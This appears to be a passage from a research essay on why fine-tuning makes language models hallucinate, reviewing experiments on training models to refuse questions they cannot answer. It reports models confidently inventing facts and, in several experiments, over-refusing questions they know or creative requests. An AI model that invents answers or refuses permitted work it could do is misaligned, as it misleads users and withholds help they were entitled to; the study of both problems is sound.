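Filtering removes most of the harmful demonstrations when the developer draws one sample per question. With 30 samples, the model guesses correctly at least once on almost every question it doesn't know the answer to, and the training set is nearly as bad as one written by a person. If the developer keeps every correct sample, including duplicates, the share of samples on unknown questions that pass the filter stays at 10% however many are drawn.

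These figures assume that raters catch every error. If they accept one wrong answer in five, the training set with one sample per question grows from 1,000 answers to 1,200, of which 200 are false. The unknown questions now account for 280 answers, of which 100 are lucky guesses and 180 are undetected errors. Undetected errors on unknown questions outnumber lucky guesses when raters miss more than one wrong answer in nine.

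Raters could plausibly have missed that many on obscure questions. Schulman noted that labelers don't always have the information they need to check a claim, and that human approval depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they rated training data, and most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor, so there was rarely a second reader to catch mistakes. If OpenAI collected FeedME's ratings in the same way, a confident, made-up answer could have scored 7.

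Schulman's original problem applies again if FeedME's samples came from a mix of earlier models, as Leike described. A correct answer would then show only that the fact was probably within the knowledge of the model that produced it, but not necessarily within text-davinci-002's. If the earlier models generally had less knowledge than text-davinci-002, most of the facts they got right were probably within its knowledge too. The greater danger would then be that an accurate "I don't know" from a weaker model would teach text-davinci-002 to abstain on questions it could answer.

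### Whether the model stores the fact instead

Some readers of Goldberg's essay doubted that learning a true answer could make a model less truthful. One commenter thought Schulman's argument worked only if fine-tuning changed the last few layers of the network and left its stored knowledge unchanged. If training updates all the parameters, it can add "Solo" to the graph. Another commenter agreed that the demonstration would make "Solo" more likely the next time someone asked, which is what a developer wants.

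Fine-tuning can store answers in a model. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on their demonstrations for 16 passes. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began rising after the first pass, a common sign of memorisation, but they continued because human ratings kept improving.

A model that stores the facts in its demonstrations can still learn a habit of always answering. About 12% of the prompts in the InstructGPT reward data were open questions. If the 13,000 or so prompts with demonstrations had the same mix, about 1,600 of them were open questions. Even if the model stored all of those answers, nearly all the questions it later received would be about something else. The stored facts wouldn't help with those questions, but the habit would affect all of them.

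OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, gives another reason to doubt that demonstrations mainly teach a model new facts. OpenAI wrote that its procedure mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do and has a limited ability to teach anything new, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. But this claim is about capabilities, and a single fact may be much easier to teach. Experiments that fine-tune models on facts they are known to lack could compare how much the models learn the facts with how much they learn to guess.

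The first commenter also argued that updating the whole network is essentially more pretraining, and that pretraining doesn't teach a model to lie. But pretraining involves the same knowledge gap, because writers know things that the preceding text doesn't reveal. When Ouyang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, its output included the claim that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Demonstrations may reinforce a habit of guessing that a pretrained model already has.

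### InstructGPT's hallucination rates

Another commenter raised a more serious objection based on OpenAI's own data. Labelers had checked the models' answers for made-up information on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it. OpenAI published the following rates, which combine results for models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

| Model | Answers with made-up information |
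|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| SFT | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT (PPO with pretraining text) | 17.2% |

The models trained only on demonstrations made things up less than half as often as those then trained on rewards as well. The difference would be larger using the 21% rate that Ouyang and colleagues give for InstructGPT.

The rates for each model size appear only in a plot, without numbers. One commenter read the plot as showing that SFT did better only at 175 billion parameters, and by less than PPO's lead on other measures. This is hard to reconcile with the combined rates. If SFT had no advantage at the two smaller sizes and each size contributed a third of the answers, its lead at the largest size would have to be at least 28 points to produce the overall lead of 9.4. The commenter may have misread the plot, or the mix of sizes may have differed between methods. The breakdown by size is therefore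 too uncertain to justify dismissing the overall result.

But closed-domain tasks don't test Schulman's argument. The person who writes a demonstration summary and the model that learns from it both see the article, so the person isn't drawing on knowledge the model lacks. If the argument is right, we should expect a low rate of invention on such tasks after supervised fine-tuning.

PPO's higher hallucination rate may be partly due to length, since longer answers offer more chances for a mistake. If every sentence had a 4% chance of containing something invented, 7.8% of two-sentence summaries would contain an invention, and the rate would reach 17.2% between four and five sentences. The labelers' instructions may also have contributed. The reward model learned from ratings that put helpfulness first, so a fuller summary with an invented detail could have scored higher than a shorter accurate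 one. Either explanation suggests that rewards reduce hallucination only if the ratings penalise it enough.

TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, is closer to Schulman's case because the model has to answer from its own knowledge. The next table shows results for the plain prompt by model size, as percentages of all questions. "Empty" answers are true but uninformative.

| Parameters | GPT-3, false | SFT, false | SFT, empty | PPO, false | PPO, empty |
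|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 68.8 | 67.6 | 5.7 | 45.4 | 2.2 |
| 6 billion | 78.0 | 56.4 | 18.3 | 41.4 | 1.2 |
| 175 billion | 71.6 | 48.5 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 0.3 |

Demonstrations didn't make these models give more false answers than GPT-3, and the two larger models gave far fewer. This counts against the claim that supervised fine-tuning makes a model less truthful overall. But most of the improvement at the largest size came from empty replies. If all the false answers count as attempts to answer, the largest SFT model was right on about 36% of its attempts and the PPO model on about 75%. This fits Schulman's idea that demonstrations teach a model how to hedge but not when, though the support is weak because the automatic judge favored PPO and the questions test popular misconceptions rather than missing facts.

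Schulman's argument holds best for demonstrations written by someone who doesn't know what the model knows. The argument depends on this ignorance, but developers could remove it by sampling the model's answers before training to estimate which questions it knows. They could then write "I don't know" as the answer to the rest, which could solve the problem with supervised training alone, without rewards.

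## Experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

Researchers can also test Schulman's argument by sampling a model's answers before training, which lets them control how many demonstrations state facts the model doesn't know. Experiments since 2024 suggest that such demonstrations can teach a model to guess when a question is unfamiliar, as Schulman's argument predicts, and can also make it lose facts it knew before, which the argument doesn't predict.

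### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized pretrained model from Google. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple facts such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten prompts with different worked examples and collecting one greedy answer and 16 random samples per prompt. They then used the results to sort the questions into four categories.

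| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is right, but at least one random sample is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
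| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

This is a strict definition of "unknown", since a single correct answer in 170 moves a question into another category. It seems to have mostly picked out questions the models could not answer, because after fine-tuning on other questions they got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

Every training set contained 6,142 questions with correct answers and the same mix of question types. Only the share of unknown facts varied, from none to all. Training ran for 50 passes through the data. The test questions were about other people and places, so the new facts couldn't help the model answer them. A drop in accuracy therefore had to come mostly from questions the model could have answered before.

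The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the training set was unknown, accuracy on separate questions peaked at a point where the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, accuracy fell, from 43.0% on the test questions at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to measurements from all the training runs:

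accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

According to the formula, a model that has learned a training set of known facts gets about 44% of the test questions right, and one that has learned a set of unknown facts gets about 29%.

A formula like this shows only a correlation, so the researchers also removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest. This made almost no difference if training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes. After 50 passes, the models trained on the smaller, filtered sets did better, with the largest lead where the most examples had been removed. Unknown facts are therefore harmful in themselves, but only once the model has learned them. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, although Gekhman and colleagues note that this is harder when a model is learning many tasks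 with different best stopping points. OpenAI made 16 passes over InstructGPT's demonstrations, which may have been too many by this standard, though the best number depends on the model and the data.

### Lucky guesses as training data

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model got right, at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

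| Trained on | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best point | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Filtered fine-tuning trains a model on its own correct samples, which contain almost no facts from the unknown category but can contain weakly known facts, including lucky guesses. In these experiments, long training on weakly known facts lowered the model's score by more than 20 points on questions it had known perfectly, about half the drop caused by unknown facts.

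Training on a more strictly filtered set, with only facts the model always got right, gave worse results than training on facts it sometimes got right, mainly because the model did worse on "maybe known" test questions (60.1% against 69.9%). Dropping questions the model rarely gets right and keeping the uncertain ones would fit these results best.

### Forgetting or guessing

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that their models had learned to give ungrounded answers. They suspected this mainly because accuracy also fell on seven types of question that were absent from training. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on these other types, compared with up to 14 on the types in the training data.

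But the experiment doesn't show whether a model answers wrongly because it has lost the fact or because it still has the fact and guesses anyway. It also doesn't measure what matters for Schulman's argument, which is about questions the model could never answer. The models almost always got those questions wrong, whatever they had learned, and the main comparison gave them no examples of abstaining.

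The basic result also holds for other models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. For the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training set contained no unknown facts.

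The researchers then tested three explanations: a habit of guessing, too little room for new facts, and interference, in which new facts disturb the stored facts that most resemble them. They taught the smaller Qwen model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million invented names, but by no more than 4 points after a million codes.

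With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 10.3 points for the name-like places and 2.1 for the codes. It was 7.2 points for names in which the researchers had replaced one token with a piece of code, and 3.8 for names in which they had replaced two. The loss was larger for names whose internal representations in the model were closer to those of real cities before any fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is the main cause, because a general habit of guessing or limited capacity should have done as much damage with codes as with names. This is good evidence against a habit that affects every question equally, but weaker evidence against a narrower one. A model could learn to guess about things that look like its unfamiliar training examples, and a random code doesn't look like Milan. Like the original experiment, this one measures only facts the model used to know.

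Their most effective remedy that still let the model learn new facts resembles RLHF's penalty for drift. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then taught it the new facts with a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the copy's. The loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new ones. Penalising changes to the parameters worked much less well. A model trained with RLHF might therefore keep more of its knowledge because of the penalty, not because it learns from bad answers. A filtered method can include the penalty too, as SuperHF does.

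During ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's instruction data, where facts are only part of the content, the model's factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it had started. The damage in realistic training may therefore be smaller than in the controlled experiments.

Stopping early may not always help. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others in pretraining, while it learned the new facts more slowly. If the damage comes first, a developer can't avoid it by stopping before the model has learned the new facts. Mixing old facts back into the training data helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports some success with adding a small number of known facts late in training.

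### Unfamiliar questions and the labels they carry

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing Schulman's argument in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model has trouble learning the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, but can still reduce its loss by learning what those answers have in common. It then gives the same "blind guess" to every unfamiliar question, including those it sees after training. In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess that minimizes loss is the overall mix of answers to the unfamiliar training examples.

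They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right option a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. Both fine-tuned models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set moved toward equal probability for all four letters, and those of the other model moved toward an even split between B and C.

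The next test used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question and called it unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three copies of the model:

- A copy trained on the correct answer to every question gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- A copy trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions abstained more and more.
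- A copy trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, abstained about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

This supports Schulman's claim that correct demonstrations can teach a model to guess. The random assignment also shows that a model learns when to abstain only if the examples of abstention match what it knows. But the test counts against Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning taught the second copy to abstain on the right questions.

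Rewards taught guessing just as readily when they were badly chosen. Using PPO, Kang and colleagues trained models that already abstained some of the time. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. A random guess among four options is then worth

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

on average. When abstaining also earned −3, guessing was the better choice, and the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, they increasingly abstained. With those rewards, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

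### Reward models with the same weakness

A reward model is a fine-tuned language model, so its scores for unfamiliar answers can also be blind guesses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones, and when they were all wrong answers, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

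The researchers argue that scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low. When a reward model gives high scores to invented details, reinforcement learning teaches the language model to invent more of them. Human ratings could cause this through the same problem Schulman described for demonstrations. If a labeler rates an answer highly after checking that an obscure claim in it is true, a reward model that doesn't know the fact may learn to give obscure claims high scores.

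To address this, they trained the reward model on answers written by the pretrained model it was built from. Most of what that model writes about unfamiliar topics is false, so the unfamiliar examples mostly have low scores. They compared this "conservative" reward model with one trained on answers from GPT-3.5, which has learned facts that Llama 2 7B hasn't. They trained each on 10,000 answers labeled by FActScore, an automatic system that splits a text into separate claims and checks them. True claims scored +2 and false claims −3.

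| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| PPO with the ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| PPO with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative version achieved this while making at least as many true claims as the SFT model. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet series, the SFT model wrote about a small, yellow, furry dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The PPO model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

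Some of the improvement may have other causes. FActScore both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the models may have learned to make claims that it wrongly marks as correct. Llama's own answers are also closer than GPT-3.5's to the text that the reward model later scores, which could make its scores more accurate even without the extra caution.

### Human-written answers and the model's own

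Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, compared human-written training answers with a model's own, the two sources that FeedME combined. They first had Llama 2 7B write biographies, either from memory or with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. On average, 55% of the claims in the biographies written with Wikipedia were true, compared with 39% in those written from memory. Yet a model fine-tuned on the biographies written with Wikipedia scored 35.7%, slightly below the 37.9% of a model fine-tuned on those written from memory.

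A gap of 2.2 points on 183 test biographies could be due to chance, but the gap was much larger when the researchers used DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected biographies. When the model wrote the preferred biography using Wikipedia and the rejected one from memory, the score fell to 23.5%. When it wrote both from memory and the preferred one was more accurate, the score rose to 41.6%. So training a model to avoid worse answers doesn't protect it if the preferred answers contain facts it doesn't know, and in this case it made the problem worse.

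The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 requests with human-written answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. About a third of the requests called for factual knowledge. Lin and colleagues had the pretrained model write its own answers, with five human-written examples in the prompt. They didn't check these answers for accuracy. The table gives each model's results on biographies. It also shows how often, on general requests, an automatic judge preferred each model's answers over those of the model trained on human answers.

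| Training answers | Average share of true claims | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Preferred on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt only) | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | not tested |
| Written by people | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 50.0% (baseline) |
| Written by the model | 48.5% | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.1% |
| Written by the model for factual requests, by people for the rest | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 51.2% |

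Replacing the human answers to factual requests removed about seven false claims per biography and only one true one. Length probably explains part of the effect. The model trained on human answers had learned to write as much as a well-informed person would, which is one form of the guessing that Schulman described. It made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 39 for the mixed version and 29 for the pretrained model. The mixed version also did better on factual requests from a general test set, but on a third set both models scored about 54%.

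When Lin and colleagues used DPO, which trains a model toward preferred answers, to make the human-trained model more helpful, false claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography. Starting from the mixed version and adding preference pairs chosen for accuracy kept false claims to 28.5, with slightly more true claims.

### A retest on newer models

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested FLAME's supervised method on Qwen 3 4B with OpenAssistant data and found no improvement. On average, 33.4% of the claims in biographies were true, compared with 34.1% after training on human answers, and there was no gain on a broader set of subjects. The researchers point out that a model's own answers can contain invented claims, and training on those answers may reinforce the habit of inventing. This may be a bigger problem for a 4-billion-parameter model than for one with 70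 billion.

The score rose to 39.9% when the researchers removed claims that Wikipedia didn't support and had another model rewrite the remainder. This method resembles FeedME, except that it filters individual claims instead of whole answers. The result suggests that sampling from the right model and checking the samples are both important for FeedME.

Becker and colleagues got the best results by starting from the human answers and removing claims the model couldn't recall. For each claim, they wrote five questions and had the pretrained model answer each one twice. They kept the claim if at least two questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. If too little of an answer remained, they replaced it with a refusal. Of the resulting model's claims about people, 56% were true, up from 36%. But the model declined to write about just over half of the people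 (252 of 500) and made only about half as many true claims in total. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing.

One experiment tests Schulman's argument more directly than any of the earlier ones. It used three training sets built from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers the model knew.

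| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused (of 500) | True claims, as a share of all claims made | True claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers contained only claims it knew refused often. When the answers contained unknown claims, the model learned almost nothing from the refusals about when to abstain, much as with the randomly assigned "I don't know" answers in Kang and colleagues' test. Half-unknown training data was about as bad as all-unknown data. These results come from one small model and one dataset, and the answers with only known claims contained somewhat more claims.

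Becker and colleagues also compared their method with later stages of training, using OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The copy released after supervised fine-tuning refused 9 of the 500 biographies. The copy released after DPO refused 200, and the one after reinforcement learning refused 229, while the share of true claims rose from 31% to 46% and then 52%. Most of the change in refusals came with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on OpenAssistant answers cut down to what the model could recall produced 120 refusals and 47% true claims. The developers used different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but this supervised fine-tuning achieved much of the same change without training on any bad answers.

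## Supervised training on "I don't know" answers chosen for one model

In Kang and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning taught a model to abstain on the right questions, provided the "I don't know" answers matched what that model knew. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had already turned this idea into a general recipe:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set and compare its answers with the reference answers.
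2. Keep the reference answer wherever the model was right, and mark the other questions as unknown.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result in the ordinary way.

One of the two methods for marking unknown questions replaced the answer with a refusal, such as "It is not known". The other kept every reference answer and followed it with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The second method gives developers both an answer and a measure of confidence, so they can decide after training how sure the model must be before users see its answer.

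The recipe can also work without reference answers. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and marked as unsure the half of the questions on which its answers varied most. The variant ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original method did in 8 of 12 comparisons. However, if a model repeated the same mistake ten times, the variant would mark the question as one the model is sure about.

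### Ten samples per question

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has the fullest comparison of ways to train on such labels. It used Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model that had already been trained as an assistant and hardly ever admitted ignorance unprompted.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 78,899 training questions from TriviaQA. A program counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, a check that matches human judgments about 90% of the time on this dataset. A question counted as known if the share of right answers reached a threshold. In the main experiments the threshold was 1.0, so a single wrong answer among the ten made a question unknown.

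The model was trained to answer each known question with one of its own correct samples, and each unknown question with a fixed statement that the question was beyond its knowledge. Cheng and colleagues labeled 11,313 test questions as known or unknown in the same way, and the model knew 45% of them.

Fine-tuning on these targets is the same kind of training as FeedME, but the two methods differ in how refusals are chosen. FeedME's raters scored the quality of an answer. A rater who read "I'm not certain" couldn't tell how often the model would have got the question right, so the score couldn't depend on it. Cheng and colleagues' labels depend only on how often the model gets the question right.

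In the Rømer example, FeedME would keep only "1710". Cheng and colleagues' procedure would also keep the wrong dates out of the training text, but it would first count them and, based on that count, replace "1710" with a refusal. The bad answers contain information about what the model knows, and a developer can pass that information on to the model without training it on those answers.

### Moving the threshold

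The threshold sets how much doubt is enough for a refusal. The next table uses invented counts to show the training targets for five questions at three thresholds.

| Question | Right answers out of ten | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 9 | Answer | Answer | Refusal |
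| Which element has the symbol W? | 6 | Answer | Answer | Refusal |
| In which year did Ole Rømer die? | 1 | Answer | Refusal | Refusal |
| Who taught Ole Rømer at university? | 0 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

Suppose the model learns these labels perfectly and otherwise stays as accurate as before. At a threshold of 0.1, it answers four questions and on average gets 2.6 right and 1.4 wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes 0.1 right answers and 0.9 wrong ones, which is worthwhile for most purposes. Raising it to 1.0 removes another 1.5 right answers but only 0.5 wrong ones. A medical assistant might need to be that strict, but a quiz partner wouldn't.

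Cheng and colleagues measured success by the "truthful rate", the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or refuses when the label is "unknown". This rate kept rising with the threshold, and they concluded that a high threshold helps a model tell what it knows from what it doesn't. But in the example the rate rises from 72% to 90% to 100%, although the model's knowledge of itself is perfect throughout. A higher threshold labels more questions "unknown", so refusing the *Middlemarch* question then counts as truthful. At least part of the rise they measured must therefore come from how the rate is defined.

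### Six methods on the same labels

Cheng and colleagues first tried a prompt that told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then compared five ways of training:

- **SFT** on the answers and refusals described above.
- **Relabelling by confidence level**, which is also supervised. It combines eleven versions of the training set, made with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and one containing only refusals, and puts a stated confidence level before each question. A user can then make the model bolder or more cautious by changing the number.
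- **DPO**, for which they fine-tuned the model on half the training set and sampled from it on the other half to make pairs of answers.
- **Best-of-ten**, in which a reward model trained on such pairs chooses among ten answers from the fine-tuned model.
- **PPO** with the same reward model.

DPO, which Setlur and colleagues also used, learns from such pairs without a reward model. It compares the model's probabilities for the two answers with those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and gives the most weight to pairs where training has so far done least to raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

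In the pairs for questions the model knew, the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one was a refusal. For questions it didn't know, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected one was something the model had made up. The pairs therefore showed the model that refusing can be wrong, which SFT never does.

The table gives percentages of all test questions, with a threshold of 1.0. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches and was not used in training. The last row shows the results for a model that refuses every question, calculated from the labels.

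| Method | Uses rejected answers | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Correct refusals, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | No | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| SFT | No | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| Relabelling by confidence | No | 27.4 | 48.6 | 75.9 | 72.3 |
| DPO | Yes | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| Best-of-ten | Yes | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 68.0 |
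| PPO | Yes | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 65.2 |
| Refuse everything | – | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 75.4 |

Cheng and colleagues highlight that Llama-2-7b-chat can tell whether it knows the answer to up to 78.96% of the questions. That figure comes from best-of-ten, which requires ten answers and a second model for every question. When the model answers only once, DPO gives the best result, 77.9%. SFT alone accounts for about 8 of the 11 points that DPO gained over the prompt, so most of the improvement on this measure didn't require rejected answers.

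SFT made the model refuse too often. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers to only 6.0% of the test questions, but it refused 43% of the questions labeled as known. These refusals made up 19.2% of the test set.

The methods that use rejected answers recovered much of this loss. If the model had answered every known question correctly and refused the rest, it would have had 45.1% correct answers. SFT fell 16.5 points short, PPO 9.2, best-of-ten 6.7 and DPO 5.8, so DPO closed about two-thirds of SFT's gap. This is a rough measure, since a model can also be right about a question labeled as unknown. DPO also made the model answer more questions it should have refused. It refused 70% of the unknown questions, compared with 84% after SFT.

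The results on Natural Questions suggest that much of the effect of the rejected answers was to make the model answer more often, rather than to teach it to tell known questions from unknown ones. Only 25% of the questions in Natural Questions were known, compared with 45% in TriviaQA, and all three methods had a lower truthful rate there than SFT. DPO gained 5 points in correct answers but lost over 8 in correct refusals. Cheng and colleagues also attribute this to preference training encouraging the model to answer. Refusing every question in Natural Questions would have scored higher than any method did, partly because the truthful rate counts an unnecessary refusal and an invented answer as equally bad.

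DPO also needed some imitation to work, so Cheng and colleagues added the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.01. Without it, the truthful rate was 66.1%, about the same as with the prompt alone. The model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal sentence that the scoring program searched for, so some of the drop may be due to wording.

### Labels that go out of date

The labels describe the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes the model. In Zhang and colleagues' results on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the pretrained LLaMA-7B got 38% of the test questions right, and 64% after ordinary fine-tuning on similar questions. Some of the gain probably came from learning what kind of answer the questions called for, so the model must already have had many facts that didn't show in its first answers.

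The version of R-Tuning that replaces answers with refusals used those first attempts to decide which answers to replace. The trained model answered 44% of the questions and got 86% of those right. The comparison below shows the results of both kinds of training as shares of all questions.

| Training of LLaMA-7B | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64% | 36% | 0% |
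| R-Tuning with refusals | 38% | 6% | 56% |

R-Tuning prevented 30 wrong answers per 100 questions but also eliminated 26 right ones. The model was left with about as many right answers as it had before any training.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured this drift. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on the rest. On MMLU, the model had originally given the correct option a probability below 50% on 5,175 questions, and that probability rose on 69% of them. On TriviaQA, only 12% of the low-scoring questions improved. A rise also doesn't mean that the model now knows the answer, so labels for short factual answers may become outdated more slowly than the MMLU figure suggests.

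Their remedy, CRaFT, uses this trial run to find the questions on which the model is improving, and leaves them out of the refusals. It also prefers known questions that the model answers with high certainty and unknown ones where its certainty is low. They score the result with

score = correct − wrong × (correct before / wrong before)

where all four terms are shares of the test questions. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses at random, which makes this a harder test than the truthful rate.

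On TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 23.3 when trained with CRaFT and 19.7 when trained with ordinary refusal labels. The gain came from fewer wrong answers (12.9% instead of 18.3%). Correct answers also fell, from 41.3% to 38.5%, although Zhu, Ma and colleagues present CRaFT as a fix for over-refusal. Correct answers fell in seven of their eight comparisons with ordinary labels. CRaFT seems to make the model more cautious and better at choosing when to refuse.

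Another way to keep the labels current is to re-estimate them during training. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *KARL*, a reinforcement-learning method that did better than R-Tuning in their tests.

Labels made for one model also don't suit another. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on the labels of two other models of the same size. Its truthful rate was 69% with Mistral-7B-Instruct's labels and 62% with Baichuan2-7B-chat's, compared with 75% with its own. It refused 28% and 36% of all test questions, respectively, despite knowing the answers. The other models' training sets contained more refusals, which explains some of the worse results, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch. But it does show that a developer who releases a new model has to sample answers to the whole training set again. FeedME's ratings, which OpenAI may have collected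 on several earlier models, couldn't have provided labels specific to one model.

### Questions near the boundary

Even with fresh labels, ten samples are a noisy measurement. At a threshold of 1.0, a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time counts as known only if all ten samples are correct, which happens in 35% of runs. Two runs would therefore label it differently 45% of the time. R-Tuning's basic version asks each question only once, so one lucky guess is enough to label a question as known.

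These errors are concentrated on questions where the model is unsure. For such questions, the training set has an answer to one and a refusal for another that is very similar. Zhu, Ma and colleagues found many of these conflicting pairs by comparing the model's internal representations of the questions, and blame them for part of the over-refusal.

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes discarding these questions. Its method, GeoDe, trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the network at a given point in the text to predict whether the model's answer will be right. The probe divides the space of internal states with a flat boundary, and GeoDe uses a question's distance from that boundary as a measure of confidence. On the tenth of the questions closest to the boundary, the probe did little better than chance.

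GeoDe keeps the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary and fine-tunes the model to answer those on one side and refuse those on the other. An and colleagues score each model from 0 to 100 on a combination of how well it answers known questions and refuses unknown ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GeoDe scored 77.1 on TriviaQA and R-Tuning scored 74.4. On Natural Questions, which the training set didn't include, the scores were 64.0 and 58.7.

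The results for Qwen3-8B in the next table show where the gain comes from. "Before the answer" means the probe's numbers come from the end of the question, and "after the answer" means they come from after the model's reply.

| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, no selection | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| R-Tuning, only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers | 76.2 | 60.0 |
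| GeoDe, farthest quarter, before the answer | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| GeoDe, farthest quarter, after the answer | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| GeoDe, middle quarter, before the answer | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| GeoDe, nearest quarter, before the answer | 73.2 | 58.0 |

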